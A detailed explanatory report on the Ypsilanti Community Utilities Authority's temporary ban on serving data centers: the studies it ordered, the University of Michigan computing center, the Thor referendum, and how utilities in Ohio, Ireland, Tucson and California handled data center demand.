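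On these assumptions, neither salt nor heat from the computing center would be much of a problem at the plant. The effects would be greater in the sewers near the site, where less sewage from other sources dilutes the discharge. The calculation leaves out any salt in the chemicals the operator adds.

YCUA already has rules it could apply. The sewer use ordinance of Ypsilanti Township (2010) regulates discharges to the plant and sets permit requirements for connections. The Ypsilanti Community Utilities Authority (2024) also expected that year to adopt its first limits on PFAS, a group of long-lasting synthetic chemicals. Some specialized coolants contain PFAS, so the applicant should disclose which coolants it will use and whether they could reach a drain.

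If the discharge is ordinary and the pipes have room, YCUA has no sewage-related reason to refuse service. If the discharge is too salty, hot or contaminated, YCUA could require on-site treatment and regular tests, and cap the volume. It should refuse service only if the discharge would overload the system or make the plant violate its permit despite these measures.

### What would YCUA have to build, and who would pay?

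The infrastructure study turns those results into a list of construction projects, with a price and a completion date for each. YCUA needs to know exactly where the applicant will connect, when it will open and how firmly it has committed to building. The university chose Textile Road in August 2026, so the engineers no longer have to study Willow Run as well.

The study must also look at redundancy, meaning whether the system can keep working when one part fails. An average capacity figure would not show that. In March 2026, the plant's incinerator was out of service because of a broken blower motor, which Blackburn described to the board as a single point of failure.

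If the existing system is adequate, YCUA can connect the data center. If the system needs work, YCUA could require the applicant to pay for the work and wait for service until it is finished. Refusing service would make sense if the work were impossible or the applicant would not pay.

The resolution is unclear about who pays for the analysis. It lists the upgrades and the analysis, followed by "the costs of which shall be borne by any center" seeking service. That could refer to the upgrades, the analysis or both. Whichever it means, YCUA may have to pay the consultants first, because it can't approve any data center during the ban. If neither project connects, YCUA's existing customers could end up paying for the analysis.

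YCUA could ask applicants for a deposit to cover the research. It already takes deposits from developers. In April 2026, its engineering manager recommended returning about $10,000 to the developer of a church on Bemis Road. That was the balance of money YCUA had held mainly as security for construction. YCUA should choose the data center consultants itself, so that an applicant who pays for the work doesn't control it.

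### How a large customer changes everyone else's rates

Finch reported that the township asked YCUA to find out whether existing customers could end up paying for data centers. But a large customer can also lower other customers' bills by sharing the fixed costs, and in 2025 one of YCUA's managers expected the computing center to do so.

In a simple system where everyone pays the same rate:

price per gallon = fixed costs ÷ gallons sold + cost of supplying one more gallon

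The figures in this example are illustrative and don't come from YCUA's accounts. A utility sells 10 million gallons of water a day and has fixed costs of $18.25 million a year, or $5 per 1,000 gallons. Buying and pumping the water costs another $3 per 1,000 gallons, so it charges $8. A data center then starts buying 500,000 gallons a day. The table shows the effect on a household that uses 60,000 gallons a year and previously paid $480.

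| What happens | Price per 1,000 gallons | Change in the household's yearly bill |
|---|---|---|
| The data center connects and needs no new construction | $7.76 | $14 lower |
| It needs new pipes and pumps costing $1.5 million a year, which all customers share | $8.15 | $9 higher |
| The utility builds them, then the data center cuts its use by 80% | $8.36 | $21 higher |
| The utility builds them, then the data center leaves | $8.41 | $25 higher |

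At the original price, the data center would contribute about $912,500 a year toward fixed costs. Other customers gain if the new construction costs less than that each year and lose if it costs more. The construction loan may last 20 years or more, and if the data center stops buying water before then, other customers could have to cover the remaining payments.

A utility can remove most of this risk by making the data center pay for the construction in advance. It could instead require the data center to make a minimum annual payment until the loan is repaid, even if it uses no water, and to provide a bank guarantee in case the company fails. The water works association advises utilities to recover the full cost of serving data centers through connection and development charges. It warns local governments against waiving those charges to attract investment, because other customers then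 pay more.

The rate study therefore needs the applicant's expected purchases over the life of the loan, the earliest date it could leave and proof that it can pay. It should also cover whether a higher peak would increase what the Great Lakes Water Authority charges YCUA. Any saving on sewage would probably be smaller, since a data center that evaporates most of its water has less sewage to pay for.

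If the applicant would cover the cost of serving it even in the worst case, YCUA has no reason to refuse it over rates. If it would cover that cost only by buying as much as it promised, YCUA should require a minimum payment. YCUA should turn down an applicant that refuses those terms, because other customers would have to cover the shortfall if it bought less.

### The environment and emergencies

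The environmental review is the vaguest item on the list, because the resolution names it without describing it. YCUA should limit it to matters it can control. The Textile Road site is beside the Huron River, but YCUA says it sends its treated sewage through a pressure pipe to the Lower Rouge River in Wayne County. Salt from the computing center would therefore enter the Lower Rouge, although the center's opponents usually mention the Huron. The association warns that salty or warm discharges can harm aquatic life.

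The review should also compare cooling systems, because a design that saves water may need more electricity, according to a University of Michigan guide for local officials (2026). Power plants use water too, so a design that saves YCUA's water could increase water use elsewhere. One study cited by the association estimates that about 75% of data centers' water consumption is indirect, mostly through electricity. The applicant should provide water, electricity and discharge figures for each design it considered. YCUA could require the least damaging practical option, but it would have good grounds to refuse only if the discharge would still break environmental rules.

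For the emergency study, YCUA has to decide who loses water first in a drought, a power failure or a major leak. YCUA needs to know how long the data center can run without water, how much water it will store and how quickly it can reduce its computing. YCUA could then offer service on condition that the data center cuts its use when told to. If the data center can't do that, and supplying it would leave homes or hospitals short, YCUA should refuse service.

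Data centers can also disrupt the power grid. In Virginia, dozens of them switched to backup power at the same time during routine grid operations, and the sudden drop in demand nearly caused widespread outages. YCUA's pumps need electricity, so the study should also check their backup power supplies.

Confidentiality could make all six studies harder to review. The association expects nondisclosure agreements to prevent some utilities from publishing a data center's water use. But YCUA has promised a public process and peer review, and outside experts need to see the figures to check them. YCUA should refuse to keep water volumes and discharge chemistry secret, since neither would reveal what the laboratory's classified computer was working on.

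### Progress so far

YCUA planned to find its experts through a request for proposals, an invitation to bid for the work. Neither WEMU's report on the vote nor Bridge Michigan's article on the ban names a consultant, a price or a schedule. Ypsilanti Township says YCUA has since created a web page for its quarterly updates, public notices and technical resources. The township's own page lists news about the dispute up to November 20, 2026, but no headline announces a finding from the studies.

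YCUA's first two quarterly updates were due around July 22 and October 22, counting from the vote. They should show who is doing the work, what it costs and when each draft will arrive. The board's minutes are another place to check, because the commissioners vote on contracts as small as the one they approved in March, for about $56,000, to clear roots from sewers. A contract for the data center studies would probably cost more and so appear on an agenda.

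Another item on the April agenda suggests how long such work takes. The engineering firm OHM Advisors offered to design a replacement water main along part of one road for $89,500. It recommended finishing the design by September, about five months later. The six studies cover a regional water and sewer system and are a much bigger job, although different consultants could work on them at the same time.

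### If the studies are late

Unless YCUA's board calls a special meeting or changes its usual schedule, its last chance to vote before the 12 months end on April 22, 2027, is March 24. The board usually meets on the fourth Wednesday of the month, which in April is the 28th. If peer review and public comment take two months, the consultants would have to deliver their drafts by late January.

Unless they are reappointed, two of the five commissioners who ordered the studies will not be on the board to judge the results. Gloria Peterson's term ends on December 31, 2026, and the term of the chair, Michael Bodary, ends on February 16, 2027.

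If any study is unfinished on April 22, 2027, the ban will probably continue automatically. A late environmental review could therefore hold up a project even after YCUA had shown it had plenty of water and sewer capacity.

The board could avoid this by prioritizing the studies that matter most to a decision on service. Staff at the City of Grand Rapids (2026) have been examining the effects of data centers in four areas: industrial discharges and the treatment plant, the sewers, water distribution, and billing and financing. These closely match the first four studies on YCUA's list. Once those four studies were complete for a particular site, YCUA could amend the resolution and consider that site's application, with conditions to cover the remaining environmental and emergency questions.

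If the sewage study itself is late, YCUA will have a better reason to keep the university waiting. It could still publish the current flows, the capacity it has promised to each community and the limits of the sewers near Textile Road, so the university could design the computing center to fit them.

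## How the projects and the township responded to the ban

Nobody seriously tested the ban in its first seven months. As far as is publicly known, no data center had obtained a connection or a promise of service from YCUA by early December 2026. In that time the university chose a site, held two town halls and approved up to $785 million in construction costs. It could do all this without an answer from the utility because it does not plan to start building until late 2027. The Thor project ran into trouble because of a referendum in Augusta Township, not the ban.

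### The change of cooling system

On July 10, 2026, 11 weeks after the vote, the university told Congresswoman Debbie Dingell that it was reconsidering how to cool the computing center. She had asked what the partners were doing to protect the township from the building's demand for water. Grasso replied that they were "pivoting to and actively exploring" closed-loop cooling, which he said would "drastically reduce or eliminate" daily water use for cooling. The partners were still comparing the costs and environmental effects of the two systems.

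The University of Michigan has not credited the ban with this change. The letter does not mention the ban, and on its project page the university attributes its review of cooling systems to "community feedback" about water and energy. Residents had been complaining about water before YCUA voted. The timing is consistent with either the ban or those complaints prompting the change, and the utility's unanimous vote could also count as feedback.

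The ban would still apply to the university if it used closed-loop cooling, because it covers data centers however little water they use. But closed-loop cooling would help the university in court, because YCUA would have to justify refusing a customer that used hardly any water. That would be a sensible reason to change the design, but nobody at the university has given it.

The change is also less final than it sounded in July. By November the university was evaluating "several cooling technologies" and balancing their use of water, energy and space. That month Giella reported an estimate of up to 650,000 gallons a day, which is higher than the university's earlier estimate for evaporative cooling. A fully closed system would need far less, so evaporative cooling appears to still be an option.

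The choice of cooling system greatly affects how much wastewater YCUA would have to treat. If the center bought 650,000 gallons a day and returned half to the sewer, it would use 6.5% to 8% of the plant's spare capacity. With closed-loop cooling and 200 people on site, it might send about 3,000 gallons a day, or less than 0.1% of that capacity. YCUA should ask for the university's decision in writing so that its consultants model the right design.

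The university has reasons to hesitate over a closed-loop system that rejects heat through fans. Such a system generally uses more electricity and needs more outdoor equipment. The university plans for a maximum of 100 megawatts, so each extra megawatt used for cooling would leave one less for computing. More fans could also make it harder to keep noise within the limits the university has promised, 61 decibels by day and 55 at night.

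The university is also studying the use of reclaimed wastewater (treated sewage) for cooling instead of drinking water. It has not named a supplier, but YCUA is the obvious candidate, since even 650,000 gallons a day is only about 3% of what its plant discharges. The university would then still depend on YCUA, whose resolution makes no exception for reclaimed water. Treated sewage also usually contains more salt than tap water, so the operator would have to drain the cooling towers more often and might send more water to the sewer.

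### Why the university chose Textile Road

The university announced on August 11 that it would build at Textile Road. It described the site as a buildable location near power and water, according to Gardner (2026), in *U-M affirms Ypsilanti $1.2B computing center site; township officials vow fight*. YCUA had barred the university from that water almost four months earlier, but the university still counted access to it as an advantage of the site.

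On its project page, the university also cites the site's light-industrial zoning and the township's previous approval of a large Amazon distribution center there. The university says its building would be much smaller than Amazon's and bring less traffic, and that it would keep about 80% of the 124 acres as green space. The comparison is fair for traffic and land, but a warehouse does not need its own electrical substation.

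The university said Willow Run, the site township officials had preferred, was impractical. The contamination there is stable if undisturbed, but construction would require measures to stop it from spreading. The site also had complicated ownership problems, and solving them would have required a level of local government support that "ultimately was not achievable".

This last reason deserves some skepticism, because it shifts part of the blame to the township, and the contamination might have ruled out Willow Run anyway. But the dates make it plausible. Township leaders told the regents in February 2026 that they preferred Willow Run, and the university began another round of environmental and legal checks there at their request. On March 31 the township's trustees opposed a Los Alamos facility anywhere in the township. If the university's account is right, the township's opposition to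 both sites helped put the building on the riverside site, which the township had tried hardest to avoid.

The ban probably had little effect on the choice between the two sites, since both depend on YCUA. Michigan Public (2026) reported that the township's attorney, Doug Winters, responded to the announcement by repeating that "we don't want them anywhere in this township."

### The town halls and the regents' vote

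The university held town halls on September 9 and October 1 to present its plans and answer questions. It had already chosen the site, so residents might still influence the design but had little chance of changing the location. The university had held earlier open houses on campus in September 2025 and in the township in January 2026.

One regent, Paul Brown, thought this was not enough. In August he called for a halt to the project because the university had not talked enough with the people most affected. He said the university was forcing the project on them in a way that "looks like environmental racism".

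On November 19 the regents voted 7-1, with Brown opposed, to approve up to $785 million in construction costs for the project. Grasso called it one of the university's most needed research initiatives and promised to monitor its utility use and protect the river. The university also committed $5 million over five years to the greater Ypsilanti area, equal to about 0.6% of the construction costs. Township officials were unimpressed. Allnutt quoted the response "We don't want your community benefits" in a headline.

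The university's "Responsible Development Pledge", which includes paying for the infrastructure the project needs, is a more useful offer for YCUA. A service agreement with that promise and a minimum annual payment would protect the utility much more than a pledge on a website, and would address most of the township's concern about other customers' rates.

The regents approved the money without a promise of water. They may have expected the ban to expire, or thought the university could win in court. The project page still describes the municipal utilities as having "plenty of existing capacity" for cooling water and sanitation, and says the university will buy any municipal water it needs through YCUA. So the university is planning on YCUA eventually serving it.

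Money may be a bigger obstacle than water. The university's $1.25 billion budget for the project includes $300 million from Los Alamos, $220 million from the university, $630 million in financing that the university will arrange and $100 million from the state. Los Alamos is due to be a tenant in the building, according to *U-M approves $1.25B supercomputing research center despite community pushback* (Nissen, 2026). The university describes the laboratory's share as part of an agreement, but Los Alamos has not yet committed the money. Without it, the university would have to replace almost a quarter of the budget.

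### What the ban can still stop

Even a computing center that used no water for cooling once running would need some from YCUA for drinking, toilets, sprinklers and hydrants, and for filling the cooling system before startup. The ban covers all of these uses because it has no minimum volume.

Some of these needs are easy to meet in other ways. If the closed loop held 300,000 gallons, tanker trucks carrying 5,000 gallons each could fill it in 60 trips, and the operator would seldom have to refill it. The university could install a tank for fire protection. Supplying 1,500 gallons a minute for two hours, for example, would take 180,000 gallons.

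Sewage from the toilets is the harder problem. If the building produced 3,000 gallons a day, a 5,000-gallon truck would have to come about every 40 hours, and the hauler would need a treatment plant willing to accept the load. The university could apply to build a septic system or a small treatment plant instead, but the site is beside a river and contains wetlands. A sewer connection would be far simpler, so the ban could cause trouble even for a building that used very little water.

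Whether it will do so depends on the construction schedule. The table compares the university's published timeline with what each stage would require from YCUA.

| Stage | University's schedule | What it needs from YCUA |
|---|---|---|
| Site studies and design | September 2026 to March 2027 | Information about nearby mains, sewers and capacity |
| Final design and first purchases | January to July 2027 | A reliable promise of service |
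| Construction | From late 2027 | Water for the building site, then permanent connections |
| Opening | 2030 (Giella gives 2031) | Full service |

The university does not need a physical connection before the 12-month ban ends on April 22, 2027. If construction starts in October 2027 at the earliest, it will begin at least five months after the ban ends. To prevent the building from opening in 2030, YCUA would have to refuse service for almost three more years.

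The university needs a promise of service before it needs the service itself. The engineers are due to finish the design between January and July 2027, and the ban ends about halfway through that period. They can work on the building's structure and electrical systems without an answer from YCUA, but they need one to choose the cooling system and the size of the pipe connection. The university could also lose money if it ordered evaporative cooling equipment and YCUA then refused to supply the water.

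If the ban ends on time, the university would still have about three months to settle these questions before the design is due. If YCUA's studies run late, the ban could continue through the whole design period. That would give the university a practical reason to choose closed-loop cooling, whatever prompted its July announcement, because a late or unfavorable answer would be much less of a problem for a design that needs 3,000 gallons a day than for one that needs 650,000.

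### Wells, another supplier or waiting

The university could still get water elsewhere during the ban. A single well could supply a closed-loop building, which would need 3,000 gallons a day, or about two gallons a minute, but it would not solve the sewage problem. The university has also promised, in the July letter and on its project page, not to use local groundwater or the Huron River. Breaking that promise would give its opponents a much stronger argument than any they have about YCUA's capacity.

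The site is in far eastern Washtenaw County, so the university could ask a water system in neighboring Wayne County to extend a main. But Michigan's constitution requires a utility to get a township's consent before laying pipes in the township's roads, and Ypsilanti Township would presumably refuse. The university would also need a separate agreement for sewage. All this would probably take longer than the ban's first 12 months.

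Waiting is the easiest course for the university because it avoids a lawsuit, and the university has had other work to do during the ban, including its environmental studies. The ban is not much of an obstacle if it ends before the university needs service, but it gives YCUA time to prepare. YCUA will have used that time well only if it has capacity figures and proposed conditions ready when the university asks for a commitment.

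### The referendum on the Thor project

Thor needed Augusta Township's permission to use much of its site. The township's board voted unanimously on July 22, 2025, to conditionally rezone 522 acres for the data center, although its planning commission had recommended against the rezoning in May, according to Planet Detroit (2026). Those acres had been zoned for farming and homes. The remaining 300 acres or so were already zoned for industry, The Sun Times News reported. Opponents collected enough signatures to put the rezoning on the ballot.

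Phil Santer, the chief operating officer of the economic development group Ann Arbor SPARK, urged people to consider the project's benefits but took no position on how they should vote, according to WEMU's *Augusta Township voters to decide fate of data center rezoning* (2026).

On August 4, 2026, voters rejected the rezoning by 2,314 to 269, according to Washtenaw County's *UnOfficial Election Results* (2026). Nearly 90% voted no in each of the township's two precincts. Turnout was about 44%, so people who voted no made up 38% of all registered voters, a large share for a primary election. Residents also filed petitions to recall all seven members of the board, according to WEMU's *Augusta Township voters overturn Data Center rezoning* (2026).

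The ban did not cause this defeat. The dispute over the rezoning began at least nine months before YCUA acted, and Planet Detroit reported that the petitioners were concerned about electricity rates, power reliability, noise and air pollution. The ban may have convinced some voters that water was a problem too, but it can hardly have changed the result with a margin this large.

Thor does not appear to have announced a new plan for the site. If Augusta Township's rules allow it, Thor could propose a smaller data center on the 300 acres already zoned for industry, which is more than twice the area of the university's site. That project would face the ban, which is more useful now as a second barrier behind the zoning than it was while the rezoning was in dispute.

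Other developers are interested in Augusta Township. *Google data center developer eyes Augusta Township for another project* (Allnutt, 2026) reported on December 4, 2026, that Panattoni, which is developing a Google data center in nearby Van Buren Township, was exploring a project there. State environmental regulators had received preliminary site plans. If the project needs YCUA's water or sewers, the ban will apply to it too.

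The case for the ban depends partly on whether a new project comes forward. Thor accounted for 3 million of the 3.5 million gallons a day in the high estimate for the two projects. If Thor drops out and nobody replaces it, the ban will mainly affect one customer, which might use at most 8% of the spare treatment capacity if half its water returned as wastewater. Panattoni's interest supports YCUA's claim that it faces a general problem, although the utility can't estimate the demand until it has a design.

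### Why the ban costs a private developer more

A private developer has a financial reason to want municipal water even if its cooling system needs almost none. Michigan exempts large data centers from its 6% sales and use tax on eligible equipment and construction, according to the Michigan Economic Development Corporation's *Enterprise Data Center Sales & Use Tax Exemption*. To qualify, a company must invest at least $250 million and create at least 30 well-paid jobs. The Michigan Legislature's *House Bill No. 4906* (2024) also requires the data center, when it opens, to use water from a municipal system that "has available capacity to serve the facility".

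If Thor spent $700 million of its roughly $1 billion on eligible equipment and materials, the exemption would save it $42 million. Thor would save more each time it replaced its servers, because the exemption lasts until at least 2050.

A developer that drilled its own well could avoid the ban but would lose the tax break unless it also obtained municipal water. The law does not set a minimum volume, so a data center might qualify by using municipal water only for its sinks and toilets. The tax break therefore gives developers a reason to ask YCUA for a connection even when they could do without one.

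The timing rules reduce the effect of a short ban. The Michigan Strategic Fund's *Enterprise Data Center Sales and Use Tax Exemption Guidelines* allow a company up to six years to meet the requirements after the state issues its certificate. The data center doesn't have to use municipal water until it opens, so it could receive a certificate during the ban and connect afterwards.

But to claim the tax exemption, the company must certify that a municipal system with enough capacity will supply the data center. While the ban is in force, YCUA can't give it a letter to support that statement. If the company buys its equipment anyway and never gets the water, the state must revoke the certificate. If that happens within 10 years, the company must repay all the tax it saved, plus interest. A lender might reasonably refuse to finance the project on those terms.

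The company could avoid that risk by waiting for YCUA's answer before applying. Only purchases made after the state issues the certificate qualify, so the company would also have to delay its spending. The state will issue no new certificates after December 31, 2029. A 12-month ban leaves plenty of time before that deadline, but a ban that YCUA kept extending might not.

YCUA's water study could therefore affect a developer's taxes. If the study found no available capacity, a data center that depended on YCUA could not honestly certify that it met the condition. The utility should expect developers to examine its figures closely and should publish its method along with the result.

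Michigan generally does not charge sales tax on purchases by its public universities, so the ban could cost a private developer more than it costs the university, whose project prompted it.

### The moratorium on electrical infrastructure

On August 18, a week after the university chose Textile Road, the township's trustees approved a 180-day moratorium on new major electrical infrastructure, according to *Ypsilanti Township passes moratorium on new major electric infrastructure* (Meerschaert, 2026). The township wanted time to decide whether its rules could deal with the project's power needs. *Ypsilanti Township eyes moratorium on power transmission to slow U-M data center* (Gardner, 2026) reports that the substation might require new transmission lines, towers and wider utility easements.

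The township almost certainly did not impose a separate pause on construction, though news reports in September could give that impression. *Ypsilanti Township fight over U-M computing center intensifies with moratorium* (LeClaire, 2026) refers to a "new pause on construction", but it describes the same 180-day moratorium on major electrical infrastructure and includes Winters's defence of that length. The township would have had little power to halt construction because, as supervisor Brenda Stumbo pointed out in the article, the university does not need township building permits.

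Electricity is in some ways a better target than water. Trucks could bring enough water for a closed-loop building, but nothing comparable could replace a 50-megawatt grid connection. The university plans to limit its backup generators to 10% of the building's load.

The township has less authority over the power supply, however, because it appoints nobody to the board of DTE, the power company. DTE does not share the university's constitutional independence, so it may need local approval for equipment outside the university's land. But DTE would build the substation on 20 acres that the university owns, and the university would pay for it, so the university could argue that its exemption covers the substation too. State regulators can also approve some transmission lines over a township's objections.

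Unless it is extended, the moratorium is unlikely to delay the project much. Counting from the vote, the 180 days end on February 14, 2027, at least seven months before construction is due to start. DTE could design the substation and order equipment in the meantime. Large transformers often take years to arrive, so uncertainty about permission could become costly if the township extended the moratorium into the summer.

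The review could have a more lasting effect than the pause. If it led to new rules on the location, height or noise of electrical equipment, DTE might have to change its route or bury some lines, or it might challenge the rules. Any of these could take longer than six months.

### Archaeological and tribal objections

The United Tribes of Michigan, an association of the state's tribes, said in an October 2026 resolution that Indigenous people traveled along the Huron River and that the area contains burials. The association asked to take part in consultations about the riverside computing center and raised concerns about noise, land use, water and electricity.

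The university responded that month that a preliminary background search had found no evidence of artifacts or culturally sensitive material at the site. In November, the state's historic preservation office described the site as "highly archaeologically sensitive", according to Michigan Public's *Ypsilanti Township data center site is 'highly archaeologically sensitive'* (2026). Both statements can be true, since a search of existing records may find nothing because nobody has dug there. The university is working with an archaeologist to assess whether artifacts or human remains could be present.

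The university's studies of the site's historical and cultural resources are due to continue until March 2027. If the archaeologist recommends test digs, winter ground conditions could delay them until spring, when the engineers are supposed to be finishing the design. If human remains are found, work could stop in part of the site while the university consults the tribes and decides what to do.

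The involvement of Los Alamos, the project's federal partner, could bring the computing center under the National Historic Preservation Act. The act requires a federal agency to consider a project's effects on historic places before funding or approving it, and to consult tribes that attach religious or cultural importance to those places. If the act applies, the agency would have to finish the consultation before committing its money, but the tribes would not have a veto.

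The university plans to leave about 80% of the 124 acres undeveloped, so it might be able to move the building away from a small find. A large burial ground could be a much bigger problem, because wetlands and the promised buffers around homes and parks limit where else the building could go. The university also needs state permits for any work that affects the wetlands, and a major layout change could require it to revise its plans for that work.

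## What other utilities have done about data center demand

YCUA paused service to data centers. Other utilities have charged them a special rate, required very large users to get a permit, or refused a single applicant. Electric companies have the longest experience with data centers, which strained power grids before many water utilities had to deal with them.

### AEP Ohio's pause

AEP Ohio, an electric company with about 1.5 million customers, stopped signing service agreements with new data centers in central Ohio in March 2023. According to the law firm Vorys, the company wanted time to study how the extra demand would affect its transmission system. Data centers in the area drew about 100 megawatts in 2020 and 600 in 2024, and the company expected 5,000 by 2030, according to Power Magazine's *Regulator Approves AEP Ohio’s Landmark Data Center Tariff*. More than 50 other customers had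 asked about service totaling more than 30,000 megawatts, 300 times the full load of the university's computing center.

Like YCUA, AEP Ohio suspended both connections and promises of service. But it honored its existing agreements, which totaled 12,219 megawatts by the time new rules took effect. That was about 20 times what central Ohio's data centers were using in 2024, so demand could keep growing for years whatever happened to new applicants.

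AEP Ohio's pause lasted 28 months. The company took 14 months to propose new rules, and the state regulator took almost as long to approve them. The regulator then ordered the company to lift the pause "as soon as possible" (PUCO, 2025).

Judging by that record, YCUA's 12-month ban looks short. But YCUA can set its own rates without a contested state hearing, which took up about half of the delay in Ohio. It also has no regulator that could order it to resume service.

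### Minimum payments

AEP Ohio replaced its pause with a tariff, a set of approved rates and terms, for data centers larger than 25 megawatts. Microsoft, Amazon, Google and others had proposed more flexible terms for all heavy users of electricity. AEP Ohio, the state's consumer advocate and the regulator's staff proposed stricter terms for data centers alone. The regulator held hearings and chose the stricter proposal in July 2025.

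Under AEP Ohio's tariff, a data center reserves capacity and pays for at least 85% of it, even if it uses less. The commitment lasts up to 12 years, including four years in which the minimum rises. A customer that leaves early owes three years of payments, and one without strong credit must provide collateral equal to half its minimum charges, according to New Project Media's *AEP Ohio touts ‘right-sized load’ as data center pipeline shrinks further*. Existing data centers are exempt unless they expand past 25 megawatts.

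Developers had 45 days to request an engineering study and pay a fee. They asked for 13,022.7 megawatts at 36 sites, less than half of the original 30,000 megawatts. By February 2026 they had signed contracts for 5,642 megawatts.

AEP Ohio argued that the tariff had filtered out speculative projects, according to the Marietta Times' *AEP Ohio says new data center tariff is working* (2026). Many of the projects that left probably were speculative, since an inquiry costs nothing and a developer can ask several utilities about the same building. But some serious developers may have left because the terms were expensive or because they had found power elsewhere during the pause. The number of projects that signed contracts doesn't show how many of the others were speculative.

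The second drop is more useful to a utility planning its system. In September 2025, AEP, the parent company, told the regional grid operator to expect about 11,100 megawatts from the projects that had paid for studies, 85% of what they had requested (AEP, 2025). Five months later, developers had signed for about half that. Paying for a study was weak evidence that a developer would go ahead. If YCUA asks for deposits to fund its own research, it should not treat everyone who pays as a certain customer.

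The Data Center Coalition, an industry group, objected that the regulator's tariff singled out one type of customer. Manufacturers also called the tariff discriminatory and asked the Ohio Supreme Court to overturn it, according to the Ohio Manufacturers' Association's *OMA Takes PUCO to Ohio Supreme Court Over Discriminatory Energy Tariff* (2025). The consumer advocate defended the tariff in a March 2026 brief, according to Scioto Post's *Battle at the Supreme Court* (2026). The court does not appear to have ruled by early December.

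The Ohio Manufacturers' Association also reported in *Utility spin is cheap. The consequences are not* (March 2026) that the regulator's staff had found AEP Ohio's load forecasts "significantly overstated", partly because the company had counted some data center demand more than once. The account is partisan, but it gives outsiders another reason to check a utility's forecasts, which YCUA has promised to allow.

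The tariff did not address every cost. In August 2026 the regulator required data centers to give 180 days' notice before returning to AEP Ohio's default electricity supply, to stop them from raising other customers' energy prices (PUCO, 2026).

A water utility could use the same method. Suppose the computing center reserved 500,000 gallons a day. With an 85% minimum, the university would pay for at least 425,000 gallons a day. If YCUA's fixed costs were $5 per 1,000 gallons, as in the earlier example of household bills, the university would pay about $776,000 a year toward them even if the center used no water. Leaving early would cost the university about $2.3 million.

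YCUA should apply the minimum only to its fixed costs. If the minimum also covered water, the university would save nothing by using less. The minimum would also encourage the university to estimate its needs honestly, because it would pay for any capacity it reserved but didn't need. If it chose closed-loop cooling and needed only 3,000 gallons a day, it would have no reason to reserve 500,000.

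Some water suppliers already support making developers pay the full cost of the infrastructure and capacity they require, as the California Water Association's *What You Need to Know About Data Centers & Water* recommends. The association's members review large requests one at a time and do not commit to service until they have shown that they have the capacity. The University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee's *Legislative Model for Data Centers 2026* (2026) also includes rules to make heavy users pay the full cost of their water service.

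### Dublin's grid connections

Ireland shows how a utility can stop connecting data centers without formally banning them. By 2021 the grid operator, EirGrid, was struggling to supply the many data centers around Dublin. The Irish energy regulator, the Commission for Regulation of Utilities, considered a moratorium, but in November 2021 it instead told the grid companies to judge each application by whether the site was in an area where the grid was under strain, whether the applicant could generate its own power, and whether it could cut its demand when asked.

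Dublin did so badly on the first test that EirGrid, Ireland's grid operator, did not expect to connect new data centers there until 2028. The restriction applied only to new applicants, so data centers with existing contracts kept growing. The industry's share of Ireland's metered electricity rose from 14% in 2021 to 22% in 2024, according to the country's Central Statistics Office. Some developers sought gas from the network to generate their own power, which moved the demand to another utility.

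In December 2025, Ireland's regulator published a lasting policy on data centers. A new data center must provide generation or storage on or near its site to match the power it requests, and must eventually meet 80% of its annual demand with additional renewable electricity from Ireland. Grid companies can still consider whether the local network has capacity.

The Irish rules require applicants to help solve the problem they would cause. YCUA could do the same by requiring on-site storage or reclaimed water use. Ireland took four years to get from its first instructions to a full policy, and a temporary restriction without a deadline can easily last that long.

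### Tucson's permit for large water users

The dispute in Tucson, Arizona, is the closest in subject to Ypsilanti's because it was about water. The developer Beale Infrastructure planned a data center, Project Blue, on 290 acres outside the city. The company needed Tucson to annex the land so the city could supply it with water, according to AZ Luminaria (2025). After strong public opposition, the city council voted unanimously in August 2025 to end negotiations.

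The council then changed the rules for other projects. Until that month, a company with zoning approval could get almost unlimited city water, AZ Luminaria reported. On August 19 the council adopted the City of Tucson's *Ordinance No. 12188* (2025), which requires very large users to apply for water separately. The vote came little more than a week after the council rejected the project, according to KJZZ's *After ousting Project Blue, Tucson adopts new city regulations* (2025).

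Tucson's ordinance covers any new customer expected to average at least about 7.48 million gallons a month (10,000 units of 100 cubic feet). That is roughly 246,000 gallons a day, enough for about 1,100 homes. No business in Tucson used that much at the time, according to the Arizona Daily Star. The ordinance also covers existing customers who want a larger meter that would take them past that threshold.

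In Tucson, an applicant has to estimate its daily, monthly and annual water demand and submit a plan for saving water, and both documents are public. City staff consider whether the city has enough water and whether the applicant will use reclaimed water for at least 30% of its needs, or another share that suits the site. The council then approves the application, rejects it or sends it back for more information. If the council approves it, the application and the plan become a binding contract.

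The strongest part of the ordinance is its enforcement. A customer may not use more than 120% of its approved amount in any year. The city can fine a customer up to twice the charges for the water involved for a first violation lasting less than a year, and up to 20 times those charges for repeated or long violations. It can also suspend service or, after a second violation, install a flow restrictor at the customer's expense.

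In Ypsilanti, the same limit would have applied to the Thor project at either published estimate. It would also have applied to the computing center at an average of 500,000 gallons a day, but not at the 200,000 that YCUA's director first gave. If YCUA had approved 500,000 gallons a day under Tucson's rules, the university could have used up to 600,000 before breaking its contract. The latest estimate of 650,000 would have required a new approval.

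YCUA would have to change some of Tucson's rules before adopting them. Tucson's staff also consider whether a project brings enough economic benefit and supports one of the city's key industries. An elected council can reasonably consider these questions, but they have little to do with running a water system, so using them could weaken YCUA's position in a dispute over its duty to serve. The ordinance also sets no limit on sewage, YCUA's main concern. It is unclear what happens if a customer starts below the water-use limit and grows past it without asking for a larger meter.

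A data center just below the limit could still use a great deal of drinking water. City staff tried to close that gap with a proposed zoning change, the City of Tucson's *Regulations for Large-Scale Data Centers* (2026). It would bar data centers below the limit from using drinking water for cooling if they are larger than 25,000 square feet or 20 megawatts.

The refusal to annex the land had a clearer effect on water use than the ordinance did. Project Blue went ahead outside the city limits, and the developer, Beale Infrastructure, switched to a closed-loop, air-cooled design that it says it developed with the county's elected supervisors. The original plan could have used hundreds of millions of gallons a year. Beale now expects to use 15,000 to 20,000 gallons a day from its own wells, according to the Arizona Daily Star, but the state's permits allow up to 96.5 acre-feet a year, or about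 86,000 gallons a day.

Tucson's refusal to supply water probably helped bring about a data center design that uses far less water, but the city also gave up the chance to write the water contract. The refusal did not stop the project. Kunichoff (2026), in *Project Blue aims for 2028 finish as data center proposals multiply*, reported on December 4 that the developer was aiming to finish in 2028.

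### The Imperial Irrigation District's refusal

On April 22, 2026, the day YCUA adopted its ban, a developer asked the Imperial Irrigation District for 880 acre-feet of water a year, or about 785,000 gallons a day, to cool a 330-megawatt data center in the California desert. The district, which delivers water from the Colorado River, refused nine days later, according to Western Water's *Data center water fight heads to Imperial County court* (2026).

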